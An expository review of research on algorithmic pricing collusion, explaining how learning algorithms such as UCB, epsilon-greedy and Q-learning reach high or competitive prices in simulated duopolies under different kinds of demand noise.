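# Algorithmic collusion under demand noise: when learning pricing algorithms keep prices high and when prices fall to the competitive level

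## Price competition, learning algorithms and the kinds of demand noise

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set a product's price, usually from data on past prices and sales. It is widespread in online retail. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped to set prices for roughly a third of the 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon. Some programs apply fixed rules. Others learn by trying out prices, recording what each one earned, and shifting towards those that earned more. When competing sellers all use learning programs, prices in simulated markets sometimes settle well above the competitive level, even though the sellers do not communicate and nobody has instructed the programs to keep prices high. Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic collusion. Competition authorities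 in France, Germany, Japan and several other countries have published policy papers on algorithms and competition.

Not all simulations end that way, and random variation in demand seems to be a large part of the reason. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) found that one family of learning algorithms reached near-monopoly prices when demand was predictable and near-competitive prices when it was noisy. However, *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found collusion with a different algorithm in a market with random demand shocks. The disagreement is easier to follow in a market small enough to solve by hand.

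### A market with two sellers

Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. Production costs nothing, so profit is simply price times sales. If a seller charges p and its rival charges p′, the seller's sales in one period are

d = a − bp + cp′

Here a is the sales each seller would make if both products were free, b is the number of sales a seller loses when it raises its own price by one unit, and c is the number it gains when the rival does the same. Both b and c are positive, and b is larger because customers respond more strongly to a product's own price than to the rival's.

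Suppose first that each seller looks after itself. Its profit is p(a − bp + cp′). With the rival's price held fixed, profit peaks where the derivative, a − 2bp + cp′, equals zero, and the seller's best reply is therefore p = (a + cp′)/(2b). A dearer rival makes a higher price worthwhile, but the best reply rises by less than half of the rival's increase. Only one common price is a best reply to itself:

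Nash price = a/(2b − c)

At this price, neither seller can gain in a single period by changing only its own price. It is the competitive benchmark throughout the literature, and a lasting price above it is supra-competitive.

Now suppose one owner controls both products and charges p for each. Sales per product are a − (b − c)p, and profit peaks at

Joint-monopoly price = a/(2(b − c))

A single owner of both products charges higher prices than separate sellers would, because it keeps customers who switch from one product to the other, while a separate seller would lose them.

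Hansen and colleagues set a = 0.48, b = 0.9 and c = 0.6. The Nash price is then 0.48/1.2 = 0.4 and the joint-monopoly price is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. Moving from the Nash price to the joint-monopoly price reduces each seller's sales from 0.36 to 0.24 units but raises its earnings by a third, from 0.144 to 0.192.

If each seller can charge only 0.4 or 0.8, four outcomes are possible. A seller at 0.4 facing a rival at 0.8 sells 0.6 units and earns 0.24, while the rival sells nothing. The table gives the seller's profit in each case.

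| | Rival charges 0.8 | Rival charges 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.8 | 0.192 | 0 |
| Seller charges 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.144 |

A seller earns more at 0.4 than at 0.8 whatever its rival charges, but both sellers would earn more if both charged 0.8 than if both charged 0.4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game for a conflict between individual and joint interest, and much of the theory on learning sellers uses it in place of a full market. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) rescales the payoffs so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. On that scale, each seller in the example gets 0.8 when both prices are high and 0.6 when both are low. If sellers could charge any price, the temptation to undercut would be larger than in the table, because a seller facing a rival at 0.8 would do best at about 0.53, where it would earn 0.256.

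To compare results across markets, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, rescale profit instead of price. Their profit gain index is

(average profit − Nash profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − Nash profit)

so that 0 is the Nash outcome and 1 the joint-monopoly outcome. The index runs ahead of the price, because profit flattens out near its peak. In the example a common price of 0.6 lies halfway between the benchmarks, but it yields a profit of 0.18 and an index of 0.75. Small values also need some care. Calvano and colleagues let their sellers choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, none of them exactly the Nash price, and two sellers who settle on the nearest price above it already show an index of about 0.12.

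### How the sellers learn

The sellers in this literature all start without knowing a, b and c. They have to find a good price from experience, and the simplest way is to use a bandit algorithm. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must decide how long to keep trying them all before settling on one. Each price a seller could charge corresponds to one of the machines. After every period, the algorithm records the profit from the price it charged and learns nothing about the other prices.

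This creates the need for exploration, which means charging prices that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. A seller that explores too little may never discover the best price, while one that explores too much gives up profit for information it no longer needs. Bandit algorithms differ mainly in how they explore. An epsilon-greedy algorithm charges the price with the highest average profit most of the time and a random price with some small probability epsilon, say one period in a hundred. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, explores without randomness. It adds a bonus to each price's average profit and charges the price with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm tries that price more often, so the algorithm eventually retries prices it has rarely charged.

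Hansen and colleagues point out that a single seller using UCB is guaranteed in theory to find the monopoly price, without any assumption about the shape of demand. But the guarantee holds only if each price has a stable distribution of profits, and a rival that is also learning makes that distribution unstable.

Q-learning extends a bandit by estimating the long-run value of each action, and it can do so separately for each situation it remembers. In the baseline of Calvano and colleagues' main study, the situation is the pair of prices charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 such pairs, each with 15 possible actions, so the algorithm keeps a table of 3,375 numbers. After each period it updates one of them, replacing the old value with a weighted average of that value and a new estimate, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best action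 in the situation that follows. Because they update one number at a time, these algorithms typically need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. The table lets the algorithm base its current price on the rival's previous price. A Q-learning algorithm without memory has only one situation and works much like an epsilon-greedy bandit.

A third kind of seller fits a demand curve to its past prices and sales, then charges the price that maximises profit along that curve. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) argue in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that this estimate-then-optimize routine is closer than Q-learning to what firms do.

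In all of these cases, a seller may or may not take its rivals' prices into account. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, call a seller informed if its demand model includes rivals' prices and oblivious if it leaves them out. Textbook bandit algorithms are oblivious by design. Sellers may leave out rivals' prices because tracking them costs money and is sometimes impossible. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of the best-selling products on Amazon used algorithms that considered competitors' prices.

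### High prices and collusion

The word collusion has two meanings in this field, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from that alone.

The economist Joseph Harrington set out a strict definition of collusion, which Calvano and colleagues adopt. It requires a reward-punishment strategy, so collusion is "not simply a synonym of high prices". A seller that cuts its price must expect its rival to respond with a temporary price war that makes the cut unprofitable. In the two-price example, a seller that drops from 0.8 to 0.4 gains 0.048 in the period of the cut, then loses 0.048 in every period when both sellers charge 0.4. Ignoring discounting, a two-period war is enough to deter the cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes this requirement of a threat as the standard position in economics.

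The wider sense of algorithmic collusion depends only on the outcome. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, use the term for persistent supra-competitive prices that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. They quote Abada and co-authors, who argue that the prices hurt consumers whatever rule produces them. Douglas and colleagues use "naive collusion" for cases where two bandit algorithms both come to charge the high price with no information about each other. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) defines collusive outcomes as prices above the competitive level and reserves "collusion" for Harrington's reward-punishment schemes.

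Calvano and colleagues insist on the strict sense for a practical reason. If prices are high only because the algorithms have failed to find a profitable price cut, they argue, firms would soon replace those algorithms, and an antitrust authority would have little to worry about. This argument is reasonable when the missed profit is large but weaker when it is too small to notice, and recent work suggests that it can be very small. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, applied the strict test to a newer type of reinforcement learning algorithm in a market without demand noise. Learned punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable in 36% of the simulations. Where punishments did not support the high prices, the best available cut would typically have raised profit by only hundredths of a percent.

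The strict definition also comes with a test, which is to force one seller to cut its price and watch how the other responds. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that Q-learning sellers can keep prices high without punishing price cuts, in which case the test will find no retaliation even though prices are high. The test is still worth running because it helps identify what keeps prices high. Sellers may be avoiding a price war, or they may have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable, and there is no reason to expect noise to affect both cases in the same way.

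### What "noise" can mean

Demand noise is random variation in sales or profit that the sellers' prices do not explain. The studies model it in at least three ways.

*Error in a seller's own observed profit.* In Hansen and colleagues' model, a seller earns the profit implied by the demand formula plus a random error, which averages zero and is independent from one period to the next. The error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/SNR and +1/SNR, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which ranges from 1/10 to 10 in their study. The error is large even at an SNR of 10, where it can reach 0.1 in either direction, about twice the 0.048 difference between the profit from two high prices and the profit from two low ones. At that ratio, the average of a hundred observations at one price has a typical error of about 0.006. At an SNR of 1/10, the same precision requires a million observations.

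Both Wu and Zeevi, and Baek and colleagues, add the random term to sales instead. Any error in sales is then multiplied by the price to give the error in profit, so a seller charging 0.8 faces twice as much profit noise as one charging 0.4.

Some demand shocks hide the rival's action. Suppose a seller charges 0.8, normally sells 0.24 units and cannot see its rival's price. One day it sells 0.18. The rival may have cut its price by 0.1, which would reduce the seller's sales by exactly 0.06 units, or demand may have been weak. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. It is mainly a problem for reward-punishment strategies. A seller that retaliates whenever sales are low will start price wars when demand is merely weak, but one that never retaliates gives its rival a reason to undercut it. In Calvano and colleagues' study of imperfect monitoring, Q-learning algorithms did learn to punish,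 and both price cuts and adverse demand shocks set off price wars.

The same random term can belong under either heading, depending on how the seller uses its data. A day of weak demand adds a small error to the average kept by a bandit algorithm that only averages its own profits, but it could mistakenly trigger a price war if the seller uses the previous day's sales to decide whether to start one.

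*Shocks that sellers see before they set prices.* A hotel that knows of a conference next week faces variable demand but no uncertainty about it. Suppose a is 0.36 in a slump and 0.60 in a boom, each equally likely, and both sellers know which it is. The Nash price is then 0.3 in the slump and 0.5 in the boom, and the joint-monopoly prices are 0.6 and 1.0. The shock changes how much a seller gains by undercutting, but doesn't make it harder to tell what its rival is doing. Against a rival at the joint-monopoly price, the best undercut gains 0.036 in a slump and 0.100 in a boom, while the expected loss from a later price war is the same in both if booms come at random. High prices are therefore hardest to sustain when demand is strong. The online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2020) discusses two papers on whether better demand forecasts help sellers to collude.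 Better forecasts show sellers which collusive price to aim for, but also when undercutting is most profitable. Miklós-Thal and Tucker give conditions under which the second effect is larger, while O'Connor and Wilson find that the net effect may go either way.

The seller's profit also changes when its rival experiments with a new price. This variation is not demand noise, because prices explain it, but an oblivious seller cannot tell the two apart and treats both as chance. The mistake does little harm if the rival's experiments are unrelated to the seller's own, but if they are correlated, the seller draws the wrong conclusion about its customers.

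### Leaving out the rival's price

The size of this mistake can be worked out exactly for a seller that fits a straight line, sales = A + Bp, to its own past prices and sales by ordinary least squares. The slope of such a line is the covariance of sales with price divided by the variance of price. True sales are a − bp + cp′ plus noise, so with plenty of data the slope comes to

B = −b + c × cov(p, p′)/var(p) = −(b − cr)

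where r is the coefficient from regressing the rival's price on the seller's own: if the seller's price was one unit higher than usual, the rival's was on average r units higher. Statisticians know this as omitted-variable bias. When both sellers raise their prices by 0.1, in the example, each loses 0.09 units through its own increase and gains back 0.06 through the rival's. The seller sees a loss of 0.03 and concludes that its customers hardly care about price. (Hansen and colleagues write in the main paper that sellers "overestimate" their own price sensitivity; the appendix makes clear that the estimate is higher only in the sense of being less negative.)

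The fitted line also passes through the averages of the data. If both sellers have charged m on average, its intercept is A = a + c(1 − r)m, and the most profitable price along it is

(a + c(1 − r)m) / (2(b − cr))

Prices come to rest when this equals m itself. Solving for m gives

resting price = a/(2b − c(1 + r))

With r = 0 this is the Nash price, and with r = 1 it is the joint-monopoly price.

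| r | Fitted slope | Resting price | Profit per seller | Profit gain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.144 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.533 | 0.171 | 0.56 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.192 | 1 |

The seller's model is also wrong in the first row, where it leaves out the rival, but the seller still ends at the Nash price. This is because the intercept includes the effect of the rival's average price and the slope is correct. Leaving out the rival raises prices only if the two sellers' prices have also moved together. If they have moved in opposite directions, r is negative and the resting price falls below Nash.

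Baek and colleagues derive a version of this pricing rule for any number of sellers. In their version too, a price correlation of 0 gives the Nash price and a correlation of 1 gives the monopoly price, or the highest price allowed if that is lower. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, connect the rule to an older idea in economics. A seller that knew the demand curve perfectly, but believed that its rival would follow every price change by a fraction r, would choose the same price as the oblivious seller. The belief is false if the rival sets its price independently, but correlated experiments affect prices as if the seller held it. *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020) traces the same bias to analysts who alternate between a high and a low price to measure how customers respond. The correlation disappears when either analyst picks the price uniformly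 at random.

The formula does not include demand noise, because zero-mean shocks of any size cancel out of the slope once there are enough data, provided they are unrelated to prices. Noise can therefore lower prices for sellers of this type only by changing r or by acting while data are still scarce. The value of r results from the prices the algorithms themselves have charged and is not a property of the market, which is why Hansen and colleagues present the cases r = 0 and r = 1 under the heading "some almost correct intuition".

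For bandits this is only an intuition, because a bandit doesn't fit a line but compares the average profit at each price. In the two-price example, suppose the rival charged 0.8 in three quarters of the periods when the seller charged 0.8, and in one quarter of the periods when the seller charged 0.4. This corresponds to r = 0.5. The seller's average profit is then 0.144 at the high price and 0.168 at the low one, so a bandit that goes by averages stays with the low price. A line-fitting seller with the same r would settle a third of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The bandit favours the high price only when the two sellers' prices match more closely. With perfect matching, the average profits are 0.192 at the high price and 0.144 at the low one, so both sellers favour the high price.

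## UCB bandits: matched experiments when demand is predictable

A bandit seller favours the high price only if its rival's price has closely matched its own. Hansen and colleagues found that when two sellers both use UCB and demand is predictable, their prices often match, even though they run their algorithms separately and cannot see each other's prices. This happens because two copies of the same rule make similar choices when they receive similar profits.

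### The UCB rule

In period t, a UCB seller computes an index for each price it could charge:

index = average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the seller has charged that price so far, and ln is the natural logarithm. The square-root term is the exploration bonus. After 1,000 periods, it is 1.18 for a price tried 10 times and 0.17 for a price tried 500 times. Because ln t keeps growing, the bonus for a price the seller has stopped charging rises slowly until the seller tries it again. An untried price has an infinite index, so the seller tries every price once before trying any price twice. If two prices tie for the highest index, the seller picks between them at random.

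The formula comes from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002), which proves that the expected number of times the algorithm picks an inferior option grows only with the logarithm of time. The proof assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that each option's mean payoff is stable. The rest of the payoff distribution can change, but a rival that is still learning changes the mean too.

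The main simulations of Hansen and colleagues use a variant called UCB-tuned, which adapts the bonus to the variability of profits:

index = average profit at that price + √((ln t / n) × min(1/4, V))

V = variance of past profits at that price + √(2 ln t / n)

A price with steady profits needs fewer trials, so it gets a smaller bonus. The cap of 1/4 is the largest variance that a payoff between 0 and 1 can have. Auer and colleagues found that the tuned version did substantially better than the plain one in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a guarantee for it. Hansen and colleagues also let their sellers eliminate a price when its index is lower than another price's average minus that other price's bonus. In that case, even an optimistic estimate for the first price is below a pessimistic estimate for the second.

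### Prices in the simulations

The simulations use the two-seller market with a Nash price of 0.4 and a joint-monopoly price of 0.8. Each seller chooses among 91 prices, from 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, and observes its own profit with a uniform error of up to 1/SNR in either direction. Hansen and colleagues ran the market 500 times at each of seven noise levels. Each run lasted 2 million periods, and they treated the last 1,000 periods as the long run. A run would last 57 years if each period were fifteen minutes, a length they mention as possible. For comparison, they let a single owner of both products learn with the same algorithm.

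| SNR | Median price, two sellers | Median price, single owner | Runs with the two prices within a cent | Two sellers' profit as a share of the best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 3% | 95% |
| 1/5 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 4% | 96% |
| 1/2.5 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 7% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 25% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 54% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 64% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 69% | 81% |

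At the three highest noise levels, the two sellers end up charging slightly more than the Nash price. The median price rises as noise falls, reaching 0.75 at an SNR of 10. If both sellers charged 0.75, their profit gain index would be 0.98, which is almost the full monopoly level. At high noise, prices are close to the competitive level but profits would be further above it, since two sellers charging 0.47 would still have an index of about 0.3.

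The last column compares each seller's profit with the most it could have earned against the prices its rival charged. By using an algorithm that ignores the rival, sellers lose only about 5% of that maximum in noisy markets but 19% in predictable ones. Calvano and colleagues' argument implies that firms would soon replace an algorithm that loses this much.

The fourth column compares each seller's median price over the last 1,000 periods of a run. Hansen and colleagues read it as a sign that the sellers' experiments become correlated when noise is low, but it shows only that the two sellers finished at the same price, not that their prices moved together while they were learning. Two sellers who had each found the Nash price would also finish within a cent of each other. Better evidence for correlated experiments comes from a proof for a simpler market and from simulations in which one seller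 copies the other.

### Why the sellers move together when there is no noise

Theorem 1 of Hansen and colleagues covers two UCB sellers who choose between two prices without noise. Under the theorem, the sellers always charge the same price from the third period onwards, and the share of periods in which they charge the low price shrinks towards zero. The payoffs from the two-price example can represent the general case.

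In the first two periods, each seller tries both prices once, in random order. If the sellers use the same order, they both charge 0.8 in one period and 0.4 in the other, so each earns 0.192 at the high price and 0.144 at the low one. If they use opposite orders, one charges 0.8 while the other charges 0.4 in each period, so each earns 0 at the high price and 0.24 at the low one.

Either way, the two sellers have identical records after two periods. A UCB index depends only on the average profits and the numbers of trials, so both sellers make the same choice in period 3. They then earn the same profit, which keeps their records identical, so they make the same choice in every later period too.

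What remains is to show that they come to prefer the high price. Take the sellers that began in the same order. Their averages stay at 0.192 and 0.144 for good, because they never again charge different prices. They charge the low price only when its bonus exceeds the bonus of the high price by more than the difference in profit:

√(2 ln t / n(low)) − √(2 ln t / n(high)) > 0.048

One trial of the low price reduces its bonus, and both sellers immediately return to the high price. They try the low price again only when ln t has grown enough for the inequality to hold. Because ln t grows ever more slowly, the gaps between trials get longer, and the number of low-price periods increases at most in proportion to ln t. In this example, sellers charge the low price in about 20% of the first 10,000 periods, 6% of the first 100,000 and 0.5% of the first 2 million.

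Sellers that try the two prices in opposite orders start with a strong preference for the low price, because it first earned them 0.24 while the high price earned 0. Each seller sees those results only once. After that, the high price always earns 0.192 and the low price 0.144. If the sellers have tried both prices equally often, the high price has the better average after more than six trials of each. From then on, the earlier argument applies.

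Each seller ends up at a price that is not a best reply to its rival's price. Undercutting would earn 0.24, but a seller can observe that profit only in a period when its rival charges 0.8 and it does not, and this never happens after the second period. No threat of punishment deters the sellers from undercutting. Their mistake resembles that of a seller who fits a demand curve to perfectly matched prices and so arrives at the joint-monopoly price.

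Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Collusive Outcomes via Pricing Algorithms*, describe the mistake in similar terms, saying that firms come to believe the market is less sensitive to price than it is. This is an interpretation, since UCB, as Baek and colleagues note, fits no demand model. A UCB seller goes wrong in comparing its average profits at the high and low prices, because each average comes only from periods when its rival charged the same price.

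The proof does not carry over directly to 91 prices. With two prices, a mismatch in the first period forces the opposite mismatch in the second, so the sellers' records always agree. With three prices, one seller may have tried its middle price against a high price while its rival tried the middle price against a low one, so the sellers can begin with different records even without noise. If they match later, the cause must be something other than an identical start. Simulations suggest that this does happen. Douglas and colleagues, who extend the theorem to other deterministic bandits, simulated UCB sellers with 100 prices and a different demand formula. Without noise, the sellers learned to charge the highest price on the grid. With noise, their prices were lower and more scattered.

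Matching seems to require that the sellers use the same rule. Bichler and colleagues ran UCB against itself and against other bandit algorithms under several demand formulas. Prices stayed high when all the sellers used the same version of UCB but fell quickly to the Nash level in markets with more than one algorithm.

### How noise breaks the matching

If each seller's profit includes its own random error, the sellers' records differ slightly from the start, so at times one charges 0.8 while the other charges 0.4. The seller charging 0.8 then earns 0 and the seller charging 0.4 earns 0.24, and both observations favour the low price.

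Hansen and colleagues explain the rest informally. If noise is strong, the sellers' early choices are nearly independent of each other. If the rival charges the high price in a share q of periods, whatever the seller does, the seller's average profit is 0.192q at the high price and 0.144 + 0.096q at the low price. The low price earns more for every value of q, by between 0.048 and 0.144. Both sellers learn this and move to the low price.

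The sellers still retry the high price of 0.8 now and then, but random differences between their records make it unlikely that they do so in the same periods. If they did, each would earn 0.192 and they might return to the high price. A seller that tries it alone earns nothing, so the average for the high price falls towards 0, while the average for the low price settles at 0.144. Like the high-price outcome, this one sustains itself because the sellers' own behaviour determines what they observe.

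The authors leave to future research how much noise it takes to move from one outcome to the other. They expect, but do not prove, that matched high prices survive small amounts of noise for very long periods, or with high probability. The example gives one reason to expect this and one reason to doubt it.

Small noise could undermine the high price when the sellers occasionally return to the low one. Without noise, both sellers return in the same period and learn nothing new. With a little noise, their indices cross at slightly different moments, so a seller will sometimes charge 0.4 while its rival charges 0.8, and earn 0.24. A few such periods make little difference, because after a million periods of matched pricing each seller has tried the low price roughly 9,700 times, nearly always earning 0.144. The average for the low price would overtake 0.192 only if the rival had been charging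 the high price in about half of all low-price trials. So if the sellers match during their early experiments, those early data keep the price high for a long time. Small noise might still bring the price down eventually, but the theorem covers only zero noise and so doesn't show whether it would.

The errors also have to differ between the sellers. If the sellers begin in the same order and every shock changes both profits by the same amount, their records stay identical however large the shocks are, and the sellers never stop matching. Some real demand shocks, such as a holiday or a recession, largely affect sellers in this common way. In *Bandits and Collusion*, an early presentation of the work, Pai, Hansen and Misra (2018) ran separate simulations with independent shocks, correlated shocks and no shocks. The published study's results concern errors that each seller experiences separately,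 so they support a claim about noise in individual sellers' profits, not about unpredictable demand in general.

### Slow learning as another explanation

Noise also makes it harder for a seller to learn. In the noisiest market, even the single owner, who has no rival, ends with a median price of 0.66 instead of 0.80. Two competing sellers might therefore charge low prices in noisy markets partly because they have not finished learning.

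The size of the noise makes this plausible. A uniform error between −1/SNR and +1/SNR has a standard deviation of 0.58/SNR. At an SNR of 10 that is 0.058, a little larger than the 0.048 profit gap between two high prices and two low ones. At an SNR of 1/10 it is 5.8, or 120 times the gap. To make the difference between two averages twice its standard error, a seller needs about 12 trials of each price at an SNR of 10, about 1,200 at an SNR of 1 and about 116,000 at an SNR of 1/10. Spreading 2 million periods evenly over 91 prices gives each price only about 22,000 trials. A UCB seller does not spread its trials evenly, but its data are clearly scarce in the noisiest market.

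Slow learning should, however, move prices in opposite directions for one seller and for two competing sellers. A seller that had learned nothing would choose prices at random, with a median of 0.55, the middle of the grid. Incomplete learning therefore moves a single seller's median down from 0.80 towards 0.55, which fits the observed 0.66, and moves competing sellers' medians up from 0.40 towards 0.55. In the three noisiest markets, the competing sellers' medians lie between 0.45 and 0.48, so they had learned that prices below the middle of the grid paid better.

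Two control simulations help separate the explanations. In the first, one seller uses UCB and the other copies its price in the same period, so the prices match whatever the noise. In the second, both sellers use an epsilon-greedy algorithm that charges a random price in 1% of periods. The table gives the median price in each case and the results of a longer run with the tuned algorithm.

| SNR | Standard deviation of the noise | Two UCB sellers | UCB seller and price matcher | Two epsilon-greedy sellers | Two UCB sellers, 10 million periods |
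|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 5.8 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 1/5 | 2.9 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 1/2.5 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 2.5 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Hansen and colleagues describe the price-matching runs as indistinguishable from monopoly at every noise level, meaning that prices match those of a single owner, which also fall when noise is high. At an SNR of 1/10, noise lowers the price from 0.80 to 0.65 even though the sellers match perfectly. Without enforced matching, the price falls to 0.47. Slow learning thus accounts for a sizeable part of the drop in the noisiest market. It accounts for much less at an SNR of 1/2.5, where matched sellers still reach 0.75 and independent ones only 0.48. The evidence that prices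 fall because sellers stop matching therefore comes mainly from noise levels around 1/2.5.

The epsilon-greedy sellers end near the Nash price at every noise level, even where UCB sellers approach the monopoly price. Their random experiments are independent of each other even when demand is predictable, so low noise alone is not enough for high prices. A single owner using epsilon-greedy also does better than one using UCB in the noisiest market, with a median of 0.79 compared with 0.66. The data at an SNR of 1/10 are therefore good enough to find the monopoly price within 2 million periods, and UCB's shortfall comes from how this version of the algorithm uses them.

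One possible reason is that the noisiest simulations fall outside the conditions for which Auer and colleagues designed UCB. They assumed payoffs between 0 and 1, but at an SNR of 1/10 noise can shift a single observation by as much as 10. The variance of the noise is then 33, while the formula for the bonus allows for at most 1/4. Unless the sellers first rescale their profits, which Hansen and colleagues do not mention, the bonus is only about a twelfth of the size needed for this much noise. The sellers would explore too little, and a few unlucky draws could lead them to eliminate a good price. At an SNR of 1 the variance is 0.33, close to the cap, so this problem affects the median's drop from 0.64 to 0.48 in the noisiest simulations but largely not its decline from 0.75 to 0.64 between SNRs of 10 and 1.

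### Longer runs and changing noise

Longer simulations should show whether noise only delays competitive pricing or collusion. Hansen and colleagues extended the simulations to 10 million periods, using 96 runs per noise level instead of 500, and described the results as statistically indistinguishable from the main ones. Some medians still differ noticeably. At an SNR of 1/2.5, the two sellers' median rises from 0.48 in the shorter simulation to 0.63 in the longer one. At an SNR of 10, it falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

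The rise at 1/2.5 counts against the view that noise of that size leads to competitive prices in the long run. The fall at 10 is consistent with the idea that small noise gradually weakens the matching. With 96 runs, either change could be due to chance, and the untuned version of UCB, also run for 10 million periods, gives 0.50 and 0.73 at the same two noise levels. The algorithm also takes the number of periods as an input, so the longer simulation is not simply a continuation of the shorter one. Both versions still give higher prices at the predictable end than at the noisy end. This pattern also appeared with logit demand, and when UCB was replaced with the Gittins index, which also scores each price and charges the one with the highest score. The level of noise at which prices begin to rise is much less certain, and seems to depend on the version of UCB and how long it runs.

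In their online appendix, Hansen and colleagues let the noise change during a run, which helps show whether early or late noise matters more. In one set of simulations, the largest possible error shrinks with the square root of the period number. In a market with an initial SNR of 1/10, it falls from 10 at the start to 1 by period 100 and 0.1 by period 10,000. For nearly all its length, such a run is at least as predictable as the most predictable market in the main simulations. Yet the two sellers' median is 0.47, the same as with constant noise. Early noise is therefore enough to keep prices low, which supports Hansen and colleagues' view that the initial experimentation, when the sellers have little data, matters most.

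The single owner's result complicates this reading, because its median is 0.67 even though it too has almost noise-free data for most of the run. Early noise must therefore also do lasting damage in some other way. Elimination is an obvious candidate, since a seller that drops a price after a few bad draws never tries it again, even when the data improve. Some of the effect on two sellers may have the same cause.

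Where the initial noise is moderate, falling noise raises prices sharply. At an initial SNR of 1/2.5, the two sellers' median is 0.74, compared with 0.48 under constant noise. Beyond an SNR of 1, the medians decline, from 0.76 to 0.68 at an SNR of 10. The authors summarise falling noise as amplifying their main result, but when demand is most predictable, the price is lower than under constant noise. Each of these simulations has only 96 runs.

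In a second set of experiments, the noise grows with the logarithm of the period number. In markets with a low initial SNR, even the single owner ends at a price between 0.50 and 0.61, so these runs are little help in judging the effect of competition. The most informative case has an initial SNR of 10. Its largest error grows from 0.07 in the first period to about 0.5 after 100 periods and 1.5 after 2 million. The single owner still finds the monopoly price of 0.80, so the noise does not prevent learning. The two sellers end at 0.53, compared with 0.75 when the noise stays constant.

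## Randomness inside the algorithm

Demand noise pushes UCB sellers towards the competitive price because it makes them try high prices at different times. Random choices inside the algorithm can have the same effect even when demand has no noise. This is why the epsilon-greedy sellers that Hansen and colleagues simulated ended near the Nash price at every noise level. The strength of the effect depends on whether the randomness lasts and on how the algorithm turns past profits into estimates.

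### How closely prices must match

Douglas and colleagues model pricing as a prisoner's dilemma. On their profit scale from 0 to 1, a seller earns 1 if it undercuts its rival and 0 if it is undercut. Each seller earns β if both charge the high price and γ if both charge the low one, with β larger than γ. Profits contain no random error, so the only randomness comes from the sellers' own choices. Wu and Zeevi point out that most theoretical work on algorithmic collusion also leaves out demand noise.

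Synchronicity measures how often the sellers' prices match. A seller's synchronicity at the high price, ξ_H, is the share of its high-price periods in which the rival also charged the high price. Its synchronicity at the low price, ξ_L, is the share of its low-price periods in which the rival also charged the low price.

At the high price, a seller earns β when the rival matches it and nothing otherwise, so its average profit is βξ_H. At the low price it earns γ when the rival matches it and 1 otherwise, which averages γξ_L + (1 − ξ_L), or 1 − (1 − γ)ξ_L. The high price therefore has the better record if

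βξ_H + (1 − γ)ξ_L > 1

In the two-price example β is 0.8 and γ is 0.6, so the condition is 0.8ξ_H + 0.4ξ_L > 1, and matches at the high price count twice as much as matches at the low price. Sellers that match equally often at both prices meet the condition if they match more than 83% of the time. Sellers that always match at the low price must match more than 75% of the time at the high price, and those that always match at the high price must match more than 50% of the time at the low price.

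If the sellers' prices are unrelated, ξ_H and ξ_L add up to 1. Since β and 1 − γ are both below 1, the left-hand side of the condition is also below 1, and the low price has the better average in every prisoner's dilemma. Douglas and colleagues call this result "no covariance guarantees no collusion". A weak positive correlation may not be enough for collusion either. In the two-price example, matching 83% of the time at both prices corresponds to an r of 0.67, whereas a seller that fits a demand line would raise its price for any positive r.

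### Experiments that never stop

Douglas and colleagues call a bandit persistently random if its probability of charging each price never falls below a fixed minimum. The standard example is an epsilon-greedy bandit with a constant epsilon.

Suppose both sellers favour the high price and each picks a price at random in 1% of periods. Half of those random picks are the high price, so each seller tries the low price about once in 200 periods. The sellers draw independently, so when one tries the low price, its rival is nearly always at the high price. These trials earn almost 0.24 on average, against 0.191 for the high price. The seller's average for the low price rises until it exceeds the average for the high price, and the seller switches.

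A seller that has already recorded 100 low-price periods in which its rival matched its price needs roughly another 100 experiments to outweigh them, which takes about 20,000 periods.

The main formal result is that epsilon-greedy bandits never learn to collude, however small epsilon is. Here, two sellers learn to collude if, from some period onwards, the high price always has the higher average payoff for both. A second result is that the low price ends up with the higher average payoff under any two persistently random rules whose price probabilities settle at fixed values. This is because independent draws from fixed probabilities have no covariance. Zero-mean demand noise should not change these results, because it averages out at both prices.

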